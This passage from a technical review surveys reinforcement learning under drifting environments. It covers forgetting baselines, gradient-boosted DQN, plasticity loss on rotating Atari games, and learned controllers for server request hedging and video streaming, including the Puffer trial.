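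Suppose the program correctly estimated a payoff at 10 and has not checked it for 100 steps. With η = 0.01 and a baseline of 0, w is 0.366 and the estimate has faded to 3.66. If the payoff has fallen by 0.09 per step to 1, forgetting has cut the error from 9 to 2.66. The bound gives 3.93 because it ignores that the two errors partly cancel. If the payoff is still 10, forgetting has made the estimate 6.34 too low. A program with another option worth 5 would then choose that worse option, and the rewards it received would not reveal the mistake.

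The effect of forgetting therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and zero is not neutral in every environment. In MountainCar, zero is higher than any possible payoff, so forgetting makes neglected states look attractive. In CartPole, each step with the pole upright earns a positive reward, so a baseline of zero makes neglected states look bad. Störck and colleagues also deliberately set the baseline high in three fixed environments where rewards are hard to find, using SsVD to encourage exploration. A high baseline would also lead the agent back to the neglected lever, but the agent would repeatedly revisit levers that have not improved.

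### Six changing environments

The main test ran each method ten times in each of six environments. In three of them, the physics changed gradually: MountainCar, CartPole with a weakening push, and an inverted pendulum on a cart that loses mass. In the other three, the rewards flipped, as in the Jelly Bean World experiments. In ChooseBox, the agent must pick up the correct one of two boxes, and which box is correct changes three times in two million steps with no visible sign. MultiPadLunarLander, which has versions with discrete and continuous controls, has two landing pads that swap roles about eight times in a million steps.

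SsVD used SAC as its base algorithm for the pendulum and the continuous lander, and DQN elsewhere. The "resets" and "regularization" columns use the same base algorithms. The table gives the average return over all of training, including losses made while adapting, and higher is better.

| Environment | DQN or SAC | With SsVD | Resets | Regularization | PPO | Learning stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
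| CartPole | 98.9 | 394.3 | 213.8 | 108.3 | **475.5** | 48.7 |
| MountainCar | −187.3 | −177.3 | −187.3 | −171.9 | **−147.8** | −200.0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 945.0 | **984.1** | 911.0 | 901.1 | 860.1 | 390.2 |
| ChooseBox | 0.7 | **1.6** | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Lander, discrete | −280.6 | 14.3 | 1.8 | 6.2 | **24.1** | −110.9 |
| Lander, continuous | −25.7 | −0.3 | −4.1 | **1.5** | −0.2 | −37.0 |

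The resets reinitialise the network's weights at fixed intervals but keep the replay buffer. The regularization method adds a penalty when the weights move away from their starting values.

SsVD outperformed both its base algorithm and resets in all six environments. It had the best average rank, 2.0 against 2.3 for PPO, but Störck and colleagues found that its lead was not statistically significant. PPO had the highest return in three environments and practically tied with SsVD in a fourth. On the weakening car, PPO was well ahead, and SsVD scored only 10 points higher than DQN on a scale where −200 means never reaching the flag. PPO failed to learn ChooseBox, and its return dropped sharply on the pendulum.

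On the discrete lander, DQN did far worse than a version that stopped learning after 200,000 steps, so continuing to learn from outdated data can evidently be worse than stopping. This comparison is less useful for MountainCar, where the frozen version's average of −200.0 means it had hardly ever reached the flag before its training stopped.

When Störck and colleagues repeated the test without drift, SsVD still improved learning in every environment except ChooseBox, where it made no difference. That is reassuring for an operator who doesn't know whether payoffs will drift, but it suggests that SsVD is partly a general stabiliser for deep Q-learning. The researchers also chose its forgetting rate and baseline after trying several values, settling on baselines of −50 for the continuous lander, 5 for ChooseBox and 0 for the rest.

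SsVD also requires a way to generate plausible states. This is easy for a car described by its position and speed, and for ChooseBox, which has only 2,016 possible states. It is harder to generate realistic camera images, or states of a system with hundreds of measurements, where most random combinations of values would never occur.

### Correcting old networks instead of forgetting

Lee and Lee (2025), in *GB-DQN*, take nearly the opposite approach and keep everything. After each change, their program freezes its existing networks and trains a new one to correct them. The new network h learns the gap between the training target and the old estimate,

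r + γ · max Q_old(s′, b) − Q_old(s, a)

and the program then uses Q_old + αh, where α is a weight fitted to the data. If the old networks give −20 and the target is now −26, the new network has to learn −6. This is gradient boosting, a standard way to build a strong predictor from a series of small corrections.

Lee and Lee prove that each added network reduces the squared gap on the training data if its output correlates with the gap. They also prove that the estimates converge to the new payoffs as the program adds more networks. A single correction may remove little of the error, because its target still includes the old networks' estimates of future payoffs. For the lever whose steady reward dropped from 1 to 0, the first new network would remove only 1 of the 100 points of error, as much as one refresh of the target network.

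GB-DQN was tested on three simulated tasks in which gravity, mass or other physical properties changed abruptly at preset episodes. The table gives the average return and standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | Acrobot | MountainCar | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −154.8 ± 85.6 | −176.3 ± 9.4 | 19.9 ± 40.0 |
| GB-DQN | −140.2 ± 88.5 | −173.7 ± 17.5 | 20.2 ± 32.6 |
| DQN with a short buffer | −149.6 ± 85.7 | −182.2 ± 13.3 | 17.1 ± 38.7 |
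| DQN with resets | −264.6 ± 130.8 | −193.2 ± 7.5 | 16.3 ± 32.6 |

GB-DQN has the best average in every column, but the spreads are much too wide to support Lee and Lee's claim that the improvement is consistent. In Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum has to swing upwards, GB-DQN leads DQN by 15 points, with a standard error of about 55. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, a good controller earns thousands of points, far more than any of these programs did, so none of them had really learned to hop.

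GB-DQN also needs a signal when the environment changes. In the experiments, the program added a network at each scheduled change, and Lee and Lee leave automatic detection to future work. When an engine loses a little force at thousands of random times, there is no obvious moment to add a network. A new network also might not correct the values near the flag, because it learns from the transitions that the car still collects and would again have to extrapolate to places the car cannot reach.

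## Neural networks that stop learning when Atari games rotate

GB-DQN trains a new network after every change. Most learning systems keep training the same network, which can become worse at learning than a new one, a decline called plasticity loss. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated this decline from the problems of stale data and poor exploration. They trained SAC on a simulated four-legged robot with nine updates per step, and it did badly. A new network of the same design, trained from the same replay buffer, soon came close to the best possible performance, so the first agent had collected good enough data but could not learn from them.

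### The rotation

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN and Rainbow agents on a repeating sequence of Atari games, keeping one network per agent throughout. Each visit to a game lasted 10, 20 or 50 million frames, depending on the experiment. Twenty million frames are nearly four days of play, and the longest runs took 50 days of computing.

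Agents scored lower on later visits to the same game, even though its rules had not changed. An agent that could still learn as well as at the start should have matched its earlier scores.

In *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with Rainbow on ten games. The agent played each game for 20 million frames and went through the list twice. On the second round, despite its earlier training, ordinary Rainbow did worse on all ten than networks that started each game from random weights.

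Many Atari cartridges contain several modes, which are variants of one game. Rotating modes did much less damage than rotating games. When Abbas and colleagues tried it, only the agent playing Breakout lost plasticity.

Plasticity loss differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills when it trains on new data. If an agent returns to Breakout and plays like a beginner but regains its old score in the usual time, it has forgotten the game but can still learn. It has lost plasticity if it trains for another four days and never regains that score. Abbas and colleagues found a repair, described below, that largely restored learning on later visits, but the agents still forgot each game while training on others. Keeping a separate policy for each game would prevent the forgetting, though forgetting may help if the old payoffs never return.

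### Inside the network

Abbas and colleagues found that each round of training changed the weights less as the rotation went on. The gradients, which determine the direction and size of each update, had shrunk, and fewer than 1 percent of the network's units were active.

If a ReLU unit's weighted inputs add up to a negative number for a given screen, the unit outputs zero and its incoming weights receive no gradient from that screen. If the sum is negative for every screen, the unit is dead, and its incoming weights stay fixed unless changes in earlier layers make the sum positive for some screen.

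In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) measured whether the weights grew, which Abbas and colleagues had not done. They did this in image classification and in PPO. In one test, a network had to recognise handwritten digits over 800 tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a new way. Accuracy rose at first and then fell steadily. Up to a quarter of the units died, the average weight kept growing, and the remaining units became increasingly redundant.

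Growing weights slow learning in a way that Lyle and colleagues work out exactly for networks with layer normalization. Because of the rescaling, multiplying all the weights before it by c leaves the output unchanged:

f(cθ) = f(θ), and therefore ∇f(cθ) = (1/c) · ∇f(θ)

Only the direction of the weights θ affects the network's output. If the weights grow threefold, the gradient shrinks to a third, and a step of a given size turns the longer weight vector about a third as much. The effective learning rate therefore falls to a ninth, even though the nominal rate is unchanged. With an optimiser such as Adam, which largely cancels the size of the gradient, the effective rate falls to a third.

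This hidden slowdown is useful in a fixed game. When Lyle and colleagues held the weights at a constant size, Rainbow often scored worse on single Atari games, and it recovered only when they deliberately reduced the learning rate. When payoffs drift, the slowdown is harmful, as it was for tabular Q-learning, although in this case nobody chose the schedule on which learning slows.

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes several other mechanisms that can make a network stop learning. They operate independently, so preventing one does not prevent the others. For example, some units become linear instead of dying. A ReLU that always receives positive inputs passes them on unchanged, which leaves the network less able to represent complicated functions.

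The share of dormant units is also an unreliable measure of an agent's performance. *PRIME* (2026) covers drones that relay emergency communications, trained with a multi-agent form of PPO. Between 40 and 45 percent of the units went dormant even when the objective stayed fixed. One version with periodic resets kept dormancy at 10 to 18 percent, yet its return dropped abruptly partway through training with no rise in dormancy. For agents that learn Q-values, *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses dormancy to describe the network but not to explain its scores.

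A more direct measure is to give the network something new to learn. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, add random offsets to a network's current predictions, train it briefly on the results and calculate

plasticity = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

A network that removes 80 percent of the new error scores 0.8. Because the offsets start from the network's own predictions, the initial loss stays about the same throughout training, which makes early and late scores comparable.

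### The target that Q-learning moves by itself

Bootstrapping changes Q-learning's training targets even in a fixed game. If these changes did serious harm, deep Q-learning would learn poorly without any drift in payoffs.

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, isolated the effect in eight small problems whose true payoffs they could compute. They trained on every state and action with exact targets, which removed sampling error, and varied how fast the target moved:

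new target = α · (reward + discounted future value) + (1 − α) · old estimate

Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 makes the target move a tenth as far each round. With γ = 0.99, the error is then guaranteed to shrink by 0.1 percent per round instead of 1 percent.

Updating the targets at full speed usually gave the fastest learning and the best final result. Slower updates helped only the two smallest networks, with 4 and 16 units per layer, and only slightly. Changes in the mix of training data had little relation to performance. Q-values diverged in only 0.9 percent of the experiments with neural networks. Using too small a network or too few samples hurt performance more than moving targets or changes in the data did.

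This is good evidence that a moving target does not by itself make Q-learning unstable. The evidence is weaker for the weakening car, because its Q-values diverged near a flag it no longer reached, while Fu and colleagues' main tests supplied data for every state. They also did not test whether a network loses its ability to learn over billions of frames.

The size of the targets may matter more than their movement. An agent's Q-values usually rise as it improves. In *Disentangling the Causes*, Lyle and colleagues imitated this rise by training networks on a fixed task, outputting random numbers plus a constant. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned a new set of numbers. The constant appears to create one dominant direction in the networks' internal signals, which masks the rest. Layer normalization reduced the damage but did not remove it.

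Training can also fail when the environment is fixed and the agent learns only from fresh data. Dohare and colleagues trained PPO, which discards old data and has no Q-learning target, to make a simulated ant walk with constant friction for 50 million steps. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode.

### Resets, new units and other repairs

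The crudest fix is to erase part of the network. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset the last layers to new random weights and kept the replay buffer. They tested this on SPR, a descendant of Rainbow, with a short training budget on 26 Atari games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, resets raised the average over the middle half of runs from 0.38 to 0.48. For SAC on simulated robots, which are scored on a different scale, the same average rose from 501 to 656.

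Performance drops briefly after each reset, which may be unacceptable in a system that serves customers. Emptying the replay buffer at each reset was highly detrimental in Nikishin and colleagues' tests, but if payoffs drift and the buffer is kept, the new layers learn outdated values from it. That may be why resets did worse than plain DQN in ChooseBox when the correct box kept changing.

Continual backpropagation, Dohare and colleagues' method, replaces a few units at a time. It scores each unit by a running average of

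|output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

and occasionally gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights. The outgoing weights start at zero, so the replacement does not disturb the network's current predictions, and a grace period protects new units from immediate removal. In one network with 512 units in its last layer, this replaced about one of them every 200 updates.

In image classification, a standard network that learned 100 classes in groups of five ended 5 percent less accurate than one retrained from scratch. Continual backpropagation eliminated this loss. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the PPO-trained ant walking when friction changed every 2 million steps. None of these experiments used DQN.

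As a repair, Abbas and colleagues tested a different activation function on the rotating games, the concatenated ReLU (CReLU). It outputs both max(0, z) and max(0, −z), where z is the unit's summed input. For z = −2, an ordinary ReLU outputs 0, while CReLU outputs the pair (0, 2). Unless z is exactly zero, one of the two outputs is nonzero and gradient can pass through it.

Lyle and colleagues combined layer normalization with periodic rescaling of the weights to their original size. With these changes, Rainbow learned about as well on the second round of ten games as a new network. But they also reset the optimiser and its learning-rate schedule at every switch between games. Like the restarted exploration in Jelly Bean World, these resets relied on someone knowing when the environment would change.

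### Recent tests on value-based agents

*Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent comparison for DQN, using a faster relative of Jelly Bean World built for the study. An agent collects mushrooms in two regions of a grid. In one region, one colour gives a reward of +4 and the other −2, while every mushroom in the other region gives −8 or −14. Every 250,000 steps, the regions swap roles and the rewarding colour changes, without any signal. All the agents used layer normalization, and the researchers tuned them on only the first tenth of their lifetime, which is closer to what an operator could do.

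DQN got slightly worse over time and PPO got much worse, the reverse of their ranking in Steinparz and colleagues' experiments. For each repair, the table compares the same agent with and without it, over 30 runs.

| Repair | What it does | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 Init | Penalises distance from the starting weights | Better | Prevented the decline |
| CReLU | Keeps half of each unit active | Better | Not tested |
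| ReDo | Resets dormant units | Better | Not tested |
| L2 | Penalises large weights | No clear gain | Largely prevented the decline |
| Shrink & Perturb | Shrinks weights and adds noise | No clear gain | Largely prevented the decline |
| PT-DQN | Splits Q-values between a slow and a fast network | No clear gain | Not tested |

The repairs that helped DQN mostly sped up its adaptation after each swap, since it had little plasticity to regain. Tang and colleagues matched the best of them with a much simpler change. They gave DQN a fading average of its recent rewards as an extra input, which lets the network infer which rules currently apply. This is like adding the hour to the van's state, with the agent's own rewards as a rough clock. DQN still needed to keep learning with this input, because it did worse once the researchers froze it halfway through.

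Combining repairs does not reliably improve results. In *Disentangling the Causes*, Lyle and colleagues found that layer normalization and weight decay worked better together than either did alone. But Bordne and Biedenkapp, who trained SAC on robots with noisy sensors, found that at every noise level, resets alone worked better than resets with layer normalization. The advantage of resets over plain SAC grew with the noise. In the hardest settings, though, the main failure was unstable Q-values rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

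The cause is unsettled. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) proposes a mechanism that pushes units' inputs steadily down, but it could not explain the losses in image classifiers with batch normalization, another common way of rescaling signals. For a value-based agent today, layer normalization with L2 Init, CReLU or ReDo is a sensible first choice, but the evidence comes from a handful of games and grid worlds, and no one has found a fix that works everywhere.

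### From whole games to slow drift

Switching from Breakout to Boxing changes the images, the physics, the effect of each action and the scoring at once. By contrast, a delivery company whose fuel costs rise gradually keeps the same roads and vans. The rotating games therefore show that a deep Q-learner can lose its ability to learn, but they provide little evidence of how soon this would happen in a single operation that changes slowly.

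Lyle and colleagues tested directly whether sudden changes do more damage than gradual ones. They trained image classifiers on random labels and replaced between 1 and 100 percent of the labels at a time. Smaller fractions were replaced more often, so the total amount of change was equal. Replacing all the labels at once did the most damage. Replacing 1 percent at a time did very little, but performance declined much faster at 10 percent. The mild result for Atari modes is consistent with this pattern.

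Even slow change can degrade learning. Dohare and colleagues also tested a data stream in which one input bit flipped at regular intervals, and the error eventually rose for every activation function they tried. The learning network had only five hidden units, too few to represent the full solution, so it had to keep adjusting. A small network in a complicated business might have to do the same, though a large one on a narrow task may never need to. The PPO ant lost its ability to walk even without drift.

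An operator can check whether a network has lost plasticity by training a new one on the same recent data. If the new network does clearly better, the old one has probably lost plasticity and needs replacing or repairing. If both do badly, the data is more likely at fault, and resetting the network will not help.

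## Duplicating server requests under a changing workload

Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022) that catastrophic forgetting, as distinct from plasticity loss, was the largest obstacle for an agent that must learn while it runs a computer system. Their main test case was a proxy, a program that passes incoming web requests to a group of servers. They simulated the servers but took the pattern of requests from a real company.

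### When a second copy helps

Some requests take far longer than others for reasons unrelated to their content, such as a server pausing to clear its memory or another program using the same machine. If an answer is late, the proxy can *hedge* by sending a duplicate of the request to a second server and using whichever answer comes first.

The simulated proxy sends each request to whichever of ten servers has the shortest queue. With probability 0.1, a request takes ten times as long as it should. Every 500 milliseconds (ms), the agent either picks a single timeout of 3, 10, 30, 60, 100 or 300 ms for all requests that arrive in the next window, or turns duplication off for that window. If a request is unfinished at the timeout, the proxy duplicates it once. The reward is the negative of the 95th-percentile delay, the time within which 95 percent of requests finish.

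Suppose that no request has to queue, and that nine requests in ten take 10 ms while the other is slowed to 100 ms. The 95th-percentile delay is then 100 ms. With a timeout of 30 ms, the proxy duplicates the slow requests, and most of the copies finish 10 ms later. If slowdowns affect the two copies independently, both are slow only once in a hundred requests, and the 95th-percentile delay falls to 40 ms. A timeout of 3 ms would reduce it to 13 ms.

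The extra copies also take up server time. A request needs 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 100 = 19 ms of work on average. If the slower copy runs to the end, a 30 ms timeout adds about 10 percent to the total work, while a 3 ms timeout doubles the work by duplicating every request. Servers that were busy 30 percent of the time can handle double the work, but if they were busy 60 percent of the time, their queues grow for as long as the duplication continues. Even the 30 ms timeout becomes dangerous once requests queue, because waiting pushes more of them past the timeout and the proxy duplicates those too.

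The best timeout therefore depends on the workload, meaning how many requests arrive and how long they take. The researchers used recordings from one day in February 2018 at a company they call AnonCo, whose cluster serves web pages and online shops. Workloads A, B and C are one-hour recordings from three of its internal services. Request rates sometimes change smoothly, sometimes jump and sometimes follow no visible pattern.

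An agent needed 728,000 decisions to learn a single workload, which is a little over four days at two decisions per second. The simulator must therefore have reused each one-hour recording many times.

### An agent trained in advance

Training a policy in a simulator and then deploying it frozen avoids learning on a live system. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues test this approach in *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It*, a shorter account of the same study. They compare the pretrained agent with an "oracle" that knows which workload is coming and uses a policy trained for it. The pretrained agent's delay was 188 percent higher than the oracle's in one workload and 38 percent higher in another.

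This happened even though the simulator was perfect, since the researchers trained and tested the agent on the same simulated servers and changed only the requests. In another test, which used three recordings that were each a day long, a policy trained on one service did worse on the others, even when two services had similar workloads.

The pretrained agent had learned from a different service, however, so the 188 percent measures how badly a policy can transfer between workloads, not how fast a policy goes out of date at a single service.

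### Queues that grow without limit

An agent that learns on the live system can adapt to its workload, but it has to try bad actions first. Without a safeguard, some agents never learned, and their queues grew beyond tens of thousands of requests.

Hamadanian and colleagues explain that once the queues are long enough, every request waits more than 300 ms, so every timeout on the list leads the proxy to duplicate every request. Only one of the seven actions, sending no duplicates, lets the queues drain, and an agent that is still choosing at random picks it about one time in seven. Meanwhile the queues grow and the agent keeps entering states it has never seen, so it doesn't spend long enough in any of them to learn to stop sending duplicates.

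The environment did not drift during this collapse. A change in workload can also cause a collapse, because a timeout that was safe at 30 percent load can overload the servers at 60 percent. Delay may rise only a little as load approaches capacity, then grow without limit once load exceeds it.

The researchers' framework for preventing such failures uses a detector to identify the current environment, which here is the workload. The agent explores once in each new environment and keeps a separate policy for each. If the system crosses a set limit, a safety monitor switches it to a fallback policy.

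When any of the proxy's queues reaches the limit of 50 requests, the fallback policy stops all duplication. The agent regains control only when every queue has dropped below 3 requests. Without this protection, agents could reach delays ten times higher than the worst delay with it.

A rule this simple works because engineers know in advance what makes the queues shrink. It is meant only to keep the queues short. If an agent never sends duplicates under a light load, its users get needlessly slow answers, but the monitor never intervenes because the queues stay short.

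### Exploring again, and keeping policies apart

Most of the experiments used A2C (advantage actor-critic), an on-policy method like PPO. A2C adds a reward for random behaviour, which the researchers reduced to zero over the first 5,000 of 6,000 training rounds. An agent that explored only at the start failed to handle new workloads, although each one lasted more than nine days. When the detector restarted exploration as each workload first appeared, the agent found a good policy for all three.

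Permanently keeping a small amount of exploration led to poor policies and was difficult to tune. In Jelly Bean World, however, DQN did well with 10 percent random actions throughout. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent loses at most one item by taking a random step on a grid, while half a second of needless duplication creates a queue that remains afterward.

Exploring again doesn't help an agent remember. When workload B returned after C and A, an agent with a single network had forgotten how to handle it. Hamadanian and colleagues tested at two speeds whether adding the workload's statistics to the input would solve this problem, as adding the hour did for the van.

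With about four days per workload, the extra inputs hardly helped. They stayed almost constant during each stretch of training, so the network did not learn how its behaviour should depend on them, and training on one workload overwrote the policy for another. With about six minutes per workload, the training data mixed all three workloads, and the single network did as well as separate policies. An input that identifies the cause of a change thus helps a neural network only if it varies enough in the training data.

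Separate policies did much better than a single network when the workload changed slowly. When it changed quickly, separate policies without the workload statistics as input did worse than a single network that had them, because the detector relied on slightly old information and often selected the wrong policy. With the statistics as input, each policy also learned to handle requests from another workload, and the separate policies did well at both speeds.

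The detector simply grouped the workloads by arrival rate and request size, and the policies still performed well when it was wrong 10 percent of the time. But somebody has to choose those two measurements, and the detector will miss a change that affects neither of them.

### Four ways to fill DQN's memory

DQN can train on old data, so a single network might be able to retain what it learns about every workload. Old transitions remain valid here, unlike in Jelly Bean World, because the agent's input includes recent arrival rates and processing times. For example, a transition from a quiet night still correctly shows what happens on a quiet night. The difficulty is keeping the right mixture of workloads in the training data.

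Hamadanian and colleagues tested Double DQN with four replay strategies on three schedules. In the first, workloads A, B and C alternate. In the second, A and B alternate for a long time before C appears. In the third, C disappears for a long time and then returns.

| Replay strategy | What it stores | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Large buffer | Practically everything | A workload that appears late |
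| Small buffer | The last million transitions | Workloads that have been away |
| Long-term and short-term | One large and one small buffer, sampled equally | A rare workload that returns |
| One buffer per workload | Up to a million transitions each, sampled equally | A workload that appears late, where it was worse than the long-term and short-term pair |

A buffer of a million transitions is too short here, although it was far too long in Jelly Bean World. It covers nearly six days, and in the first schedule each workload is absent for more than eight, so the buffer contains none of a workload's transitions when that workload returns.

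The large buffer has the opposite problem. If a new workload appears after nine million transitions, it still supplies only a tenth of the training samples one million transitions later. Pairing the large buffer with a short-term one raises that share to 55 percent, because half of each batch comes from the short-term buffer, which by then contains only the new workload. But if workload C has been absent for weeks, the short-term buffer contains none of it and the large one contains little. No buffer strategy was reliable in all three schedules, whereas A2C with separate policies was.

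DQN also needed its rewards scaled consistently. A typical delay might be 10 ms in one workload and 500 ms in another. If the network is wrong by 10 percent in both, the squared errors are 1 and 2,500, so training concentrates almost entirely on the slower workload. Without rescaling, DQN improved on B but became worse on A and C.

A2C had a separate policy for each workload, while DQN used one network for all of them, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the learning algorithm. A DQN trained on workload C alone beat every DQN trained on all three workloads, which suggests that much of DQN's disadvantage came from sharing a network. The researchers did not test a DQN that learned online with a separate network for each workload, so their results are stronger evidence for separate policies than against Q-learning. They also used only three random seeds.

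### Real changes in workload

Hamadanian and colleagues also ran the proxy on recordings in which the workload changed naturally, because switching between three recordings on a timetable is artificial. One was a stretched version of a day's traffic from a marketplace service, in which the request rate rose and fell smoothly. The detector divided this traffic into three environments. Using a separate policy for each reduced the 95th-percentile delay by 22 percent on average compared with a single A2C network, and at some points the difference was twofold.

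Although the changes were slow, the single network did worse than the framework at high and low request rates, and nearly as well at moderate ones. It had finished exploring when the rate was moderate, and from then on it only fine-tuned what it was already doing. Much as with the neglected lever, it had stopped trying the timeouts that would have become better.

A second recording, from a catalogue service, switched often between idle and busy periods. The single network trained on a mixture of both, so it was less likely to forget either. It still did poorly in the idle periods, because delays in the busy ones were several orders of magnitude larger and dominated its training. Separate policies avoided this problem without rescaling.

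The researchers also tried *model-based change-point detection* (MBCD), a method that needs no knowledge of web traffic. It learns to predict the next state and starts a new policy when its predictions fail consistently. At its default settings it created hundreds of policies. They then tuned it to create about as many as their own detector did, but on the marketplace recording it still did no better than the single A2C network.

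Such a method assumes that the environment is predictable, changes abruptly, and then stays the same for some minimum time. Web traffic is noisy even when nothing has changed, so a failed prediction is weak evidence. The marketplace workload changed without clear breaks. The catalogue workload had them, but they came too close together, and the method started new policies at random. DARLING's guarantees depend on similar assumptions.

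A simple detector succeeded because people had chosen the arrival rate as its input. A change in workload shows up directly in the arrival rate, while a detector that uses whole transitions has to distinguish the same change from fluctuations in ten queues.

### Protecting old behaviour without labels

Anyone using separate policies must decide where one workload ends and the next begins. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2023) proposes *locally constrained policy optimization* (LCPO), a method that does not require this decision.

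They illustrate it with a grid of nine squares. When the centre is safe, the shortest route runs through it and loses 3 points. When the centre contains a trap, the best detour loses 5. The agent can see whether the trap is there. An A2C network learned the short route, forgot it after the trap appeared, and had to learn it again when the trap went away 12,000 training rounds later. A look-up table, which stores its entries separately, did not forget the route.

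LCPO makes a network behave more like the table. At each update, it trains on fresh data and also draws stored examples whose conditions differ clearly from the present ones. It then looks for the change in the network's weights θ that most improves performance on the fresh data, subject to

D(θ_old, θ; stored examples) ≤ c

where D measures how much the action probabilities change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and c is a small limit, 0.0001 in the experiments. The agent never learns from the old rewards. It uses the old situations only to check that its behaviour in them stays the same.

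The program needs only a measure of distance between two sets of conditions to choose the stored examples, which is easier than finding boundaries. On one smoothly varying test signal, a slight increase in MBCD's sensitivity caused it to flag 34 changes, none at a meaningful break. In some experiments, MBCD created between 3 and 7 policies depending only on the random seed.

The table gives the proxy's 95th-percentile delay in ms, averaged over ten random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals. This version of the task had two extra timeouts. The range for LCPO covers three settings of its distance threshold.

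| Method | Workload 1 | Workload 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy trained in advance on all conditions | 984 | 509 |
| LCPO | 1,048 to 1,076 | 586 to 617 |
| Double DQN | 1,701 ± 47 | 633 ± 7 |
| A2C | 1,716 ± 710 | 604 ± 109 |
| SAC | 1,854 ± 245 | 644 ± 27 |
| MBCD | 1,701 ± 112 | 678 ± 38 |

On the first workload, Double DQN's delay was 73 percent higher than that of the best policy trained in advance, while LCPO's was 7 to 9 percent higher. The methods were much closer on the second workload, where plain A2C did about as well as LCPO. The scores exclude the first 3.5 million decisions, which would be about 20 days of operation, so they don't reflect delays during early learning. The comparison also leaves out the earlier framework's separate policies.

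DQN did better than LCPO in some of the same study's tests on simulated robots, which moved in a changing wind that the agents could observe. On a robot arm that reaches for a target, Double DQN beat LCPO under all four wind patterns and, in three of them, nearly matched the best policy trained in advance. Its buffer kept every transition, which was reasonable because the input included recent wind, so old examples remained largely correct. But on a one-legged hopping robot, Double DQN scored at most about half as much as LCPO.

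### Choosing the quality of a video

The second test case in Hamadanian and colleagues' main study is video streaming. A server sends a video in pieces of four seconds and picks one of six quality levels for each. The viewer's device stores pieces that it has not yet played, and the video stalls if this store runs out. For each piece, the agent receives

quality − change in quality − μ · stall time

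where μ sets how heavily a stall counts. The non-stationary element is the viewers' connections. The researchers generated five artificial groups of users, with faster or slower and steadier or less steady connections, and switched between them.

Separate A2C policies performed almost as well as policies trained for each group in advance. They also outperformed a simple rule that chooses video quality based on how much video is buffered, while a single A2C network did not.

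Fallback policies can also keep an agent from learning to handle risky situations. At first, this agent controlled the stream only when plenty of video was stored, and the simple rule took over below a threshold. This prevented most stalls, but the agent got no practice at handling low reserves, which it would eventually have to manage. The researchers therefore gave it false readings of how much video was stored. If the device held 18 seconds, for example, the agent might be told 5, and its later readings followed from that number. It could then "run out" and learn from the penalty while the viewer still had 13 seconds left. The threshold fell to zero as training went on.

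The method depends on being able to calculate, with simple arithmetic, how the video buffer fills and empties. It let the agent avoid the long stalls of unprotected training, which early on could last as long as the video itself, without hurting its final performance. An agent has no equally simple way to calculate how ten overloaded servers would have behaved.

### The Puffer trial

Both test cases were simulations. Puffer, a free television website run by Stanford researchers, offers evidence from real viewers. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned visitors to one of five methods for choosing video quality, without telling them which. The main experiment ran for about eight months in 2019 and included 13.1 years of total viewing time.

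| Method | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Simple rule based on the video in store | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | Reinforcement learning in a simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| MPC-HM | Planning from recent speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | The same, more cautiously | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
| Fugu | Planning with a neural network trained on Puffer's own data | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

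Pensieve had beaten the simple rule in earlier tests, but on Puffer its picture quality was clearly worse. It stalled slightly less, but the difference was within the margin of error, which was between 13 and 21 percent for each method. The comparison is not entirely fair to Pensieve, because its training rewarded data sent per second, while the other methods aimed directly at picture quality. Yan and colleagues then retrained Pensieve on connection speeds recorded at Puffer and got broadly similar results.

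Training in the simulator also caused problems for other kinds of learning. When the researchers trained Fugu's network on simulated connections, it did far worse with real viewers than any of the other methods. Real connections vary in ways that replaying recorded speeds doesn't reproduce.

Learning by trial and error on the live site would also be slow. The researchers calculated that telling apart two methods whose true performance differs by 15 percent takes about two years of viewing time. A reinforcement learner has to detect the effects of much smaller changes in its own behaviour.

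### Whether daily retraining helped

Fugu's network predicts how long the next pieces of video will take to arrive, and a conventional planner uses the predictions to choose the quality of each piece. Yan and colleagues retrained the network every day on the previous 14 days of data, in case the internet or the audience changed. To check whether this was necessary, they also ran versions that had not been retrained since February, March, April or May 2019. In tests that lasted until January 2020, they could not find any benefit from daily retraining.

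This is the best evidence so far that changes in a real environment may do almost no harm to a learned system's performance. But with margins of error like those in the main experiment, the trial could easily have missed a benefit of 5 or 10 percent.

Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever (2024), in *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning*, examined a much longer period of almost 900 days. Daily retraining improved picture quality by only 0.17 percent compared with a network that was never retrained. It reduced stalls by 4.17 percent on average, but in some months the retrained network stalled half as much as the old one and in others twice as much.

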